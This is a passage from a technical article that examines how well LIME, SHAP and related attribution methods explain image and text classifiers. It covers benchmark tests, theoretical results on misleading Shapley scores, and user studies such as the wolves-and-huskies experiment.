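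The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. If a classifier recognises scanned invoices by their identification codes, a correct explanation highlights those codes. Once ROAR removes the codes, a new classifier can learn to recognise invoices by their text instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR would then score the correct explanation poorly.

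Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant information can hide an effect, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible but not certain, because a model can ignore useful information. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies a dataset's key features, which seems the better reading. ROAR also gives one result for a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular picture is right.

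The shape of the removed area affects ROAR as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed importance maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR result. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry maps, and found the same bias in ROAD, a variant of ROAR.

Because of this bias, one result that seems damaging to SHAP is only weak evidence that Deep SHAP found the wrong pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to several methods on a set of small photographs. With Deep SHAP's maps, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. But pixel maps tend to be speckled, and when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours often have nearly the same colour. The paper also found that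 smoothing another method's maps improved their result.

Hase and colleagues trained one classifier on both complete and incomplete inputs. This avoids the change of model if developers use that classifier for the predictions, the explanations and the tests.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose relevant inputs they already know. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them so that no prediction used more than ten words. They then used LIME to select ten words, which on average included more than 90% of the words the model had used.

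A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential remaining word, did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect there. This supports LIME's use of copies with many words missing. But the test was fairly easy in other ways. The number of words requested matched the models' limit, so LIME didn't have to determine how many words mattered. The test also didn't penalize irrelevant words, so if a prediction used four words, LIME could list those four with six irrelevant ones and still get a perfect result. And LIME used 15,000 copies for each explanation, three times the software's default for text.

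To test explanations of a neural network against a known answer, researchers have to create that answer. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim and colleagues planted shortcuts in small artificial images. Each image could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, and a rule determined its label. Under a simple rule, the label depended only on whether the large box was present. Under one of the complex rules, the small box determined the label if the large box was present, and the letter determined it otherwise. After training a network on the images, the researchers checked whether it had learned the rule by comparing its outputs on images that differed in a single object.

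They counted a map as successful if more than half of its total score lay on the relevant objects. They tested Deep SHAP but not LIME. Deep SHAP did reasonably well on average under the simple rules and clearly worse under the complex ones. With one exception, no method succeeded on every type of image under any complex rule. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds lowered the results further.

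Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what the map is supposed to show. If both boxes are present under the complex rule above, the letter can't change the label, so the benchmark counts a score on the letter as an error. But SHAP also averages over combinations without the large box, where the letter does determine the label, so even exact Shapley values could give the letter a nonzero score. If only the large box is present, the label depends on the small box, which a map can't highlight because it isn't in the image.

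In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele avoid much of this ambiguity by building networks in which some regions can't affect the output. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and pass each through the network separately, with its own classifier at the end. The output for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any score outside it must be wrong. The bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one, which reveals methods that highlight anything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it. Grad-CAM did this, highlighting both photographs.

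The study didn't include LIME or SHAP, but it tested two other methods that hide parts of the input. Occlusion, which covers one small square at a time, did well because covering part of a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. RISE did badly because it scores a pixel by the average output over the copies that keep it, so a pixel with no influence gets the average output instead of zero. LIME and SHAP measure how much a unit changes the output, so with enough copies they should give the disconnected photographs scores close to zero. Most of their errors would probably come from sampling noise or from superpixels that cross the border between two photographs. A good result would prove little about the scores inside the top left photograph, because the correct distribution there is unknown.

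A method that passes such a test on one kind of data can fail on another. In the brain-scan study by Siegel and colleagues, Grad-CAM often missed the correct region and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted many irrelevant ones, though both had done well on ordinary photographs. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, did best on the scans and less well on the photographs. The 2016 result for LIME comes from short lists of words and very simple models, so it is poor evidence that LIME finds the right patches in a modern image network. The identification codes in the 2026 study by Telnoff and colleagues are closer to current practice, but the evidence that classifiers use them came from earlier research. The right answer for a single document is therefore less certain than in a network built for the purpose.

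### Agreement with human outlines

Many studies ask people to mark the relevant part of the input and measure how much it overlaps with the displayed part, which avoids building special models. This tests plausibility, because people mark the evidence they would use themselves.

Low overlap can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model uses unexpected evidence, as when the classifier recognises a baseball bat by the player and the glove. High overlap is also ambiguous, because a method could find the bat by its edges without using any information about the classifier.

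DeYoung and colleagues show how far the two standards can diverge. They used a language model to classify film reviews and ranked the words in four ways. One ranking used attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a combined representation inside the model. The table gives each ranking's agreement with the words people marked, from 0 to 1, and its averaged results on the other two tests.

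| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with people only slightly better than chance, but had the best results on the other two tests. Someone who judged the rankings by human agreement would have chosen attention weights. But on two of the seven datasets, LIME also agreed best with people. It had the highest comprehensiveness on six. Part of this advantage probably comes from LIME computing its scores by removing words, as the test does.

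Human outlines are still useful for questions about people, such as whether a doctor would accept an explanation. They can also serve as a known answer if researchers have independently confirmed that the model uses only the outlined part.

### Searching directly for a sufficient part

If a user mainly wants a part that is enough for the prediction, scoring every unit and then choosing a threshold is a roundabout way to find it. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for such parts directly. They define a sufficient input subset as a smallest possible set of units S for which

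$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where x_S is the input with stand-ins for all the units outside S. The number τ is a threshold on the model's output rather than on the scores. For the Labrador photograph it might be a probability of 0.5.

An exact search would have to try too many combinations, so the method uses a shortcut:

1. Remove the unit whose absence lowers the output least. Repeat this until no units are left, and record the order.
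2. Start again from the empty input and restore the units in reverse order, until the output reaches τ. The restored units form one sufficient subset.
3. Set those units aside and repeat the search on the rest, until the remaining units can't reach τ.

For p units, the first search takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model. This is 1,275 runs for 50 patches, close to LIME's default of 1,000 for an image, but 125,250 for a text of 500 words. Later searches take fewer runs because fewer units remain.

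Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single unit from a subset makes the output fall below τ. A smaller subset might still exist, because the method follows only one path through the combinations. They also prove that replacing all the subsets with stand-ins at once brings the output below τ. A thresholded picture from LIME or SHAP has no such guarantee, and its hidden part may be enough for the same prediction. Both proofs apply only to the chosen stand-in, which in their work is usually the average value. If the model reaches τ with stand-ins everywhere, the method returns nothing.

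The method can also return several separate reasons. In one beer review, it found three groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a positive aroma rating. For the patient with fever and cough, with τ set to 2, it returns fever alone and cough alone. It doesn't show that each symptom alone gives 5 instead of 2, because it only checks whether the output reaches τ.

A subset that works with one stand-in may fail with another. Anchors, one of the LIME variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues, replaces the remaining units with many random values instead. It looks for a rule A, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'", that satisfies

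$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big) \ge \tau$$

Here f gives the predicted label and z is a random altered copy. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and τ is now the lowest precision the user accepts, for example 95%. Suppose the decision is whether the sickness score is below 4, and the altered copies include a cough half the time. The patient's score is 2, so the answer is yes. But the rule "has a fever" has a precision of only 50%, because the score is 5 when the cough is absent.

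The number of model runs depends on how many rules the search considers and how many altered copies it tests for each. If a rule's true precision were below 95%, the chance of 59 random copies in a row keeping the same label would be less than 5%. Checking one fixed rule with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 runs, and a search through many rules takes far more. Even if this statistical guarantee holds, up to one altered copy in 20 may get a different label, and inputs unlike the random copies may do so more often.

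A logically sufficient reason is a set of units that fixes the decision whatever values the other units take. Fever is such a reason for the decision "the score is at least 2", because with fever the score is 2 if there is a cough and 5 if there isn't. For "the score is below 4", only fever and cough together are enough.

| Method | Values of the other units | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
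| Sufficient input subsets | One fixed stand-in | The output reaches τ, and no single unit can be left out | About p²/2 runs for the first subset |
| Anchors | Random draws | The label stays the same in at least a chosen share of draws, apart from sampling error | At least 59 runs per rule for 95% precision, and many rules to check |
| Logically sufficient reasons | Every possible value | The decision never changes | Up to 2ᵐ cases to check one set if m other units are yes-or-no values |

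For a small decision tree, a program can check a logical reason quickly by looking at every leaf that the fixed values still allow. For a general model with 30 yes-or-no columns left unfixed, trying every combination would take about a billion runs, so a practical method has to use the model's internal structure. Such a method isn't model-agnostic, unlike LIME and SHAP.

The strict guarantee also suits a loan application with a few columns better than a photograph. For the loan application, it can be useful to prove that no change in the columns left out of the displayed part would alter the decision. For a photograph, the guarantee has to hold for every possible value of the hidden pixels, including patterns that no camera would record and a second, larger animal in the background. A logically sufficient part of the Labrador photograph might therefore have to include nearly all of it.

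## What the scores do and do not say about how the model works

Even when a picture passes a sufficiency test, readers can draw conclusions from it that don't follow from how LIME and SHAP compute their scores. They may conclude that a unit with a low score doesn't matter, or that a score shows what would happen if the unit changed. They may also take the picture as a record of the model's reasoning, or a highlighted unit as a cause of the outcome in the real world.

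### What a correct score establishes

A correctly computed score is a weighted summary of how the model's output changes when particular stand-ins replace particular units. In the Labrador photograph, the patch's score of 0.30 means that showing the patch instead of grey raises the probability of "Labrador" by 0.30, on average over all orders. The same patch could have a different, equally correct score if the stand-in, the division into units or the weighting were different.

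The summary leaves out most of the information. Ten patches have 1,024 combinations, and SHAP reduces the outputs for all of them to eleven numbers, the base value and ten scores. Many different models therefore share the same scores. The sickness model outputs 0 for a patient with neither symptom and 2 for a patient with both. If it output a for either symptom alone, each symptom's score would be

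$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a - 0) + (2 - a)\big] = 1$$

The model's output for a single symptom, a, cancels out, so each symptom scores +1 whether a is 5, 1 or −100. Removing one symptom from the patient with both changes the output from 2 to a, so a symptom can score +1 whatever effect removing it has.

### Units that matter but score zero

Suppose the sickness model output 0 instead of 2 for a patient with both symptoms. It would then be an either-or model, which outputs 5 for exactly one symptom and 0 otherwise. For the patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is

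$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5 - 0) + (0 - 5)\big] = 0$$

Removing either symptom changes the output by 5, but both symptoms score zero, so any threshold above zero hides them. More samples wouldn't change the scores, because zero is the exact value. SHAP requires the two scores to be equal and to add up to the difference between the output and the base value, which is 0 here, so both must be zero.

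LIME can do better on this model. If each combination appears once and t sets the kernel width as before, each symptom scores −5(1 − t)/(1 + t). The score is 0 for an infinitely wide kernel, about −0.83 at a width of √(0.75d), and close to −5 for a very narrow kernel. The width changes only the size of the score here, whereas it could reverse the sign in the original sickness example.

SHAP's score of zero also depends on the stand-in. If each symptom occurs independently in half of the patients in the background data, the average output is 2.5 whether no symptom or one symptom is known, and each symptom scores −1.25. But random stand-ins don't always prevent such zeros. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example in a model with three yes-or-no inputs.

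They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one logically sufficient reason from which no member can be left out. Their model outputs the second input if the first is 1, and the third input otherwise. Each stand-in is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Inputs | Output | Sufficient reasons | Score of first input | Score of second input | Score of third input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | First and second; second and third | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
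| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | First and second | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

In the top row, the first input scores zero although it helps to guarantee the output. In the bottom row, the third input scores 1/8 although the switch selects the second input, so changing the third wouldn't affect the output. The third input scores above zero because SHAP also considers combinations in which the switch is unknown, and in those combinations it determines the output half the time.

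Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 possible models with four yes-or-no features, each on all 16 combinations of feature values. They report the share of models with at least one problem, which makes the problems look more common than they are for individual predictions. Dividing the number of cases of each problem by the roughly one million predictions gives an upper limit on the share of predictions with that problem, since one prediction can contain several cases.

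| Problem | Models with at least one case | Predictions affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant input ranks above a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant input scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 4.0% | 0.5% |

In more than 1,500 of these predictions, every irrelevant input had a score of larger magnitude than every relevant one. One such model outputs 1 for the input 0, 0, 0, 1. Changing the second, third or fourth value alone turns the output to 0, and each of them scores +0.120. Changing the first value can't turn the output to 0, yet it scores −0.172. A picture showing only the value with the largest score in magnitude would therefore show the one that doesn't matter for this prediction. The negative score reflects the fact that the model can output 0 only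 when the first value is 0. In this case, a picture limited to positive scores would show the three relevant values.

The researchers also trained decision trees on six small public datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no columns. An irrelevant column ranked above a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of the predictions, depending on the dataset, but no relevant column scored exactly zero. Misleading rankings therefore seem to be a bigger problem in practice than zero scores for relevant columns. Sampling can also distort the rankings. SHAP's software ranked the columns in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions.

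Later work shows that the problem isn't limited to very small models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no inputs, four or more, there is a model whose scores rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant input has the largest score of all. These proofs establish that such models exist, but not how often trained networks behave this way.

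### Replies and alternative scores

A defender of SHAP can answer that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance is a yes-or-no property that depends on guarantees, so a single strange input can decide it, whereas a Shapley value is an average. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that researchers had claimed more for Shapley values, and quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "no influence" means no effect in any combination. But the third input of the switch model has an effect in some combinations, even though it plays no part in the prediction that a user wants to understand. The criticism is therefore a convincing argument against reading SHAP scores as relevance, but it doesn't show an error in the calculation.

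In another reply, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output v(S) with a function that is 1 if the known values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. An input then scores zero only if it is irrelevant.

Both problems disappear. For the either-or model, only fever and cough together guarantee the output of 0, so each gets a score of ½. In the switch model, the top-row scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the bottom-row scores become ½, ½ and 0.

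The new scores also have drawbacks. They can't be negative, so they no longer show evidence against a prediction. They are also hard to compute, even for some types of classifier whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. And if a photograph is divided into 50 patches and only all 50 together guarantee the prediction, every patch would score 1/50, so no threshold could separate them.

Létoffé and colleagues therefore also offer a version that needs less computation, which runs the SHAP software on a yes-or-no output showing whether the prediction stays the same. They tested it on six small decision trees from earlier work on misleading scores. SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 predictions with the original outputs, but never did with the yes-or-no outputs. The trees were chosen because they cause problems, so 43 of 112 isn't a typical rate. The researchers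 add that this version can still fail, because Shapley values can also mislead when a model's outputs are only yes or no.

Interaction scores offer a different solution, because they show an effect that belongs to a combination of units. For two units, the interaction is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the either-or model this is 0 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −10. Each symptom has an effect of +5 on its own, and half of the −10 cancels it. A user who sees all three numbers can work out every output of the model. Tree SHAP can estimate such interactions for tree models, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022).

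However, the number of interactions grows quickly with the number of patches. Ten patches form 45 pairs and 50 patches form 1,225, not counting groups of three or more. Interactions are also harder to draw, since a pair of patches has no single place in the photograph.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for scoring groups of features. It proves that separate scores can't represent certain very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped scores. But merging units isn't enough by itself. If fever and cough were one unit in the either-or model, removing it would leave the output at 0, and the score would again be zero.

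### What would happen if a unit changed

People often use scores to decide what to change. A rejected loan applicant might see a negative score for income and conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions about the model, such a conclusion may be no better than a guess.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and an applicant earns 30,000. In the background data, half the people earn 20,000 and half earn 60,000. SHAP's score for income is then the model's output for the applicant minus its average output at those two incomes. The table shows four possible models, with their outputs as probabilities of approval.

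| Model | Output at 20,000 | Output at 30,000 | Output at 60,000 | Effect of a small rise in income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Raises the output | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Lowers the output | 0 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Raises the output | −0.20 |

A user who sees a score of zero can't tell whether a small rise in income would help, hurt or do nothing. Models A and D can be identical for every income from 20,000 to 35,000 and still have different scores, because the score also depends on the model's output at 60,000. In model D, income has a negative score even though earning slightly more would raise the applicant's chances.

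The theorem extends this argument to every scoring method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the background data. Second, if the model is a sum of functions that each take a single column, each column's score depends only on that column's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME lacks the first.

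The theorem also assumes that some of the background data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as the incomes of 20,000 and 60,000 do here. It further assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple bends further away. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

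Suppose a user has only the scores and wants to decide whether the output rises or falls with income near the applicant. Call the worst-case probability of a correct answer the sensitivity for models whose output falls, and the specificity for models whose output rises. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the scores can make the two add up to more than 1, because for any score there is a model whose output falls and another whose output does not. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on a column at all.

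This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how scores behave for trained models. The researchers proved that even for a very simple family of random curves, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each network they took 20 inputs, varied one feature by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the resulting change in the output.

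SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image results are weak evidence about the pictures that most people see, because the researchers changed single pixels rather than patches, and their version of LIME added small random noise to the input instead of removing superpixels. Still, the results for tables are good evidence against using SHAP to predict the effects of small changes to the input.

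Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers use SHAP to answer this question, whether or not it was meant to. They cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit for survival. They also cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who gave simple examples in which exact SHAP scores disagree with human intuition. Such disagreement is weaker evidence than the theorem, since intuition about sharing credit can itself be wrong.

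The theorem doesn't directly apply to a patch that is either shown or hidden, because such a patch has only two values. But the sickness scores support the same conclusion, because a score of +1 in that example is compatible with any effect of removal.

The theorem leaves some narrower tasks possible. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. For a sufficiently small change in a smooth model, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, a user can simply make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how well this works for a model whose output can't change more than L times as fast as the input. If the model is sensitive enough to change by more than ε when one feature moves by up to δ, then n random tests detect this with a probability of at least

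$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests are enough for a probability of 92%. If several features can change together, the number of tests needed grows exponentially and reaches roughly 20,000 for ten features. For a photograph with 50 patches, testing the effect of turning each patch grey alone takes 50 runs beyond the original, far fewer than LIME's default of 1,000.

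### One set of outputs, many computations

LIME and the general version of SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Two models that give the same outputs for all the altered copies of an input therefore get the same scores, apart from sampling noise, even if they work differently inside.

For example, one program for the either-or model could count the symptoms and output 5 if the count is one. Another could subtract one symptom from the other, drop any minus sign and multiply by 5. With either program, fever and cough each have a Shapley value of 0 for the patient with both symptoms, and their interaction is −10. Adding interaction scores gives a full description of the outputs, but someone has to inspect the intermediate steps to find out which program is running.

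Deep SHAP uses a network's structure, so its scores can differ between networks with the same outputs. The small network from the earlier example outputs the larger of 0 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. Another network could output x₁ plus the larger of 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1. If both inputs can only be 0 or 1, the two networks always give the same output. With (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the reference, Deep SHAP gives scores of 1.33 and 0.67 for the first network and 1.5 and 0.5 for the second. The scores differ because the networks calculate the output in different steps, but a reader couldn't work out those steps from the scores alone.

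A highlighted patch also doesn't show which of its properties affected the output. A patch with a dog's head contains the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur and a particular colour, and replacing the patch with grey removes all three at once. Galinkin cites a similar criticism from medical imaging, that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted area what in it was useful to the model. A doctor might assume that the model recognised a tumour when it was responding to a marking next to it. Galinkin also notes that a developer can build a harmful model so that its explanations look harmless.

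### Whether equally good models have the same explanations

The programs for the either-or model have identical outputs. In practice, two models more often predict about equally well without agreeing on every altered input. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) tested whether such models have similar explanations.

The researchers started with 2,400 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, meaning how natural the images looked. They excluded categories such as illustrations, which left 1,367 images. For each of six existing image networks, they kept the network unchanged and trained a small add-on to predict the average rating. They trained each add-on ten times, with different random starting values and training images.

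They then explained the predictions with LIME, Grad-CAM and a method that masks small squares of three sizes. For LIME, they divided each image into at most 150 SLIC patches and used 1,200 altered copies, replacing hidden patches with the image's mean colour.

| Network | Correlation with human ratings | The same, after removing the effect of image quality | Correlation between LIME maps from different training runs |
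|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The ratings were noisy, so even a perfect model could have reached a correlation of only about 0.82. The best networks reached about 80% of that limit.

For Grad-CAM, the correlations between different networks' maps were mostly low to moderate. With the masking method, they averaged close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. LIME's maps were similar when the researchers retrained the same network's add-on, but they agreed only weakly between networks, and the VGG pair again agreed most. Some images still had similar maps from several networks.

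The comparison with retraining shows that random variation in training can't explain most of the difference for LIME and Grad-CAM. The near-zero result for masking is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't measure how much those maps change with retraining, which would have taken about two hours per image. The agreement between training runs may also be too high as a general estimate, because the researchers retrained only the add-ons, not the networks themselves. LIME's surrogates reproduced only part of the networks' behaviour, with an average R² of about 0.44 to 0.60.

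DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins might use different parts of an image to reach similar predictions, so their maps could differ and both be correct. One map alone therefore doesn't show which parts of the image a model must use to predict the rating well. It applies to a particular trained model, and it could change if a developer replaces that model with an equally accurate one.

The study also found that the two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, by comparing the predictions with separate human ratings of quality over many images. Highlighted areas alone wouldn't have shown this, because a map might highlight a blurred face whether the network uses the blur as a sign of poor quality or as a sign that the image isn't authentic.

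### When methods disagree about the same model

LIME and SHAP can also give different explanations of the same model, and both can be correct. How often they disagree depends on the model, the settings and whether we compare the signs of the scores, their ranks or the units in the final picture.

Suppose the shape detector outputs 1 if all four patches of a shape are present, and adds 0.2 if a fifth patch is present. With a very wide kernel and each patch kept half the time, LIME gives each patch of the shape a score of 0.125 and the fifth patch 0.2. SHAP gives each patch of the shape 0.25 and the fifth patch 0.2. If software shows the four highest-scoring patches, the SHAP picture contains the whole shape, while the LIME picture contains the fifth patch and only three patches of the shape. Taking more samples would reduce the random error in each method's scores, but the scores would still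 differ.

LIME and SHAP can also give the same unit scores with opposite signs. With a very narrow kernel, LIME's score approaches the effect of removing the unit from the full input, while SHAP averages this effect with the unit's effects in other combinations. With only two units, SHAP averages two effects. If these were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, they would have opposite signs half the time. The effect that LIME leaves out would be larger in size in half of those cases, so the two methods would disagree about the sign a quarter of the time. Trained models aren't random in this way, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much disagreement the definitions alone can cause.

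Measurements on real networks also show that the methods' scores differ substantially. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, LIME sometimes predicted the effects of small changes much better than SHAP did for the same networks, so their scores can't contain the same information. Re Depaolini and Hasson compared LIME with their masking method on a model that averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions. LIME's surrogates fitted this model fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the two methods' maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers concluded that LIME couldn't replace the much slower masking method for this model.

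If two methods disagree, the user should first compare their units, stand-ins and weighting, because a difference in any of these may mean that the methods measured different things. The picture that looks more sensible isn't necessarily the one the user needs. If both methods use the same stand-in, their agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right.

### Causes outside the model

Even a perfect description of a model doesn't describe the world. Suppose a weather model uses only a barometer reading. It predicts an 80% chance of rain when the reading is low, which happens on half of all days, and 20% otherwise. The base value is therefore 50%, and on a day with a low reading the barometer's score is +30 percentage points.

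Turning the needle by hand would change the prediction from 80% to 20%, so the model depends on the reading, and the reading can get a high score even though moving the needle wouldn't change the weather. Air pressure does affect the weather, but if the model had a separate column for it and ignored that column, SHAP with independent stand-ins would give it a score of zero. The scores therefore don't show whether something affects the weather.

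A feature that affects a model's prediction may also be an effect of the predicted outcome, rather than a cause. Fever may be a useful sign of infection, so removing it from the input may lower the model's estimated probability of infection. But the infection causes the fever, so a drug that lowers the patient's temperature doesn't necessarily treat the infection.

For a loan, changing an input can directly affect the outcome, because the bank uses the model to make the decision. But closing an unused credit card, for example, might raise the score that decides the application without making the applicant any more likely to repay. A real change also usually affects several columns at once. A new job may raise a person's income but shorten their time with their current employer, so changing income alone doesn't show the effect of changing jobs.

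In the image-authenticity study, the networks predicted people's ratings, but the maps show what the networks depended on, which may not be what people looked at. Ratings of authenticity and quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well from quality alone, as the VGG networks did. A psychologist who treated their maps as evidence of how people judge authenticity could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

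To find out what influences people, researchers need evidence from people. They could change parts of an image and measure whether the ratings change, but Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that this only works if what people respond to is in a particular part of the image. Asking people to mark the parts that look authentic has the same limitation, and eye tracking may mainly record what attracts attention. If people judge an image by its overall lighting, for example, all of these tests may miss the cause, and a picture made of patches will miss it too.

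## Whether the pictures help people find a model's faults

Even a partial summary of a model can be useful if it helps people notice faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers test this by giving people explanations and a task, such as deciding whether to trust a classifier. The results are good for some tasks and poor for others, and many studies measure only whether people like or trust the explanations.

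### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions on photographs of wolves and huskies. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

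| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment's design favoured LIME. The researchers had planted the fault, and snow is easy to isolate with superpixels because it fills large, even patches that contain little of the animal. No control group answered the questions twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, since it explained both mistakes. Because everyone judged a bad classifier, the study can't show whether the explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one.

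### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The same researchers also used the newsgroup classifier that treated "Posting" as a sign of atheism. They trained a second version on messages stripped of many of the words that wouldn't be useful elsewhere.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

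Someone who looked only at test accuracy would choose the original classifier, which does worse on new pages. The researchers asked crowd workers, who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning, to choose the classifier that would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents, each with six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side.

The explanations came either from LIME or from the simpler method that repeatedly removes the most influential word. The researchers selected the documents either at random or by submodular pick, which looks for a varied set of cases. They tested each of the four combinations with 100 workers. All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. Submodular pick helped greatly, and LIME did better than the simpler method with both ways of selecting documents.

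No group saw the documents without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. The workers could also easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, whereas few people could say whether a particular gene is irrelevant to a disease.

In a further experiment, crowd workers repaired the original classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations of ten words each and marked words to remove. For each worker, the researchers retrained the classifier without the marked words and showed the new explanations to five more workers, who did the same task. A third round, again with five new workers per classifier, produced 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work.

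This is better evidence than a statement about trust, because the resulting classifier worked better on new data. A comparison group would make it more convincing, since workers who saw a plain list of the classifier's most common words might also have removed "Posting".

### Agreement with people's own answers

Lundberg and Lee instead tested whether SHAP's scores match the ones people would give. They described the sickness model to 30 people and asked them to divide the patient's score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 people read about three men whose shared prize depended on the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right and won $5, which the participants divided among them.

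In the story, the first man raises the winnings by $5 if he joins before the second man and by $1 if he joins after him, so his Shapley value is $3. The second man's is $2 and the third man's is zero. Across the two tasks, the most common human answers were much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's.

Lundberg and Lee explicitly assume that a good explanation should be consistent with the explanations of people who understand the model. But agreement with people doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. In the sickness example, a participant who split the 2 in half would agree with SHAP without using the rest of the table.

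The participants also knew the model's complete rule, whereas someone looking at the explanation of a real image classifier can only compare the picture with their own idea of the task.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots

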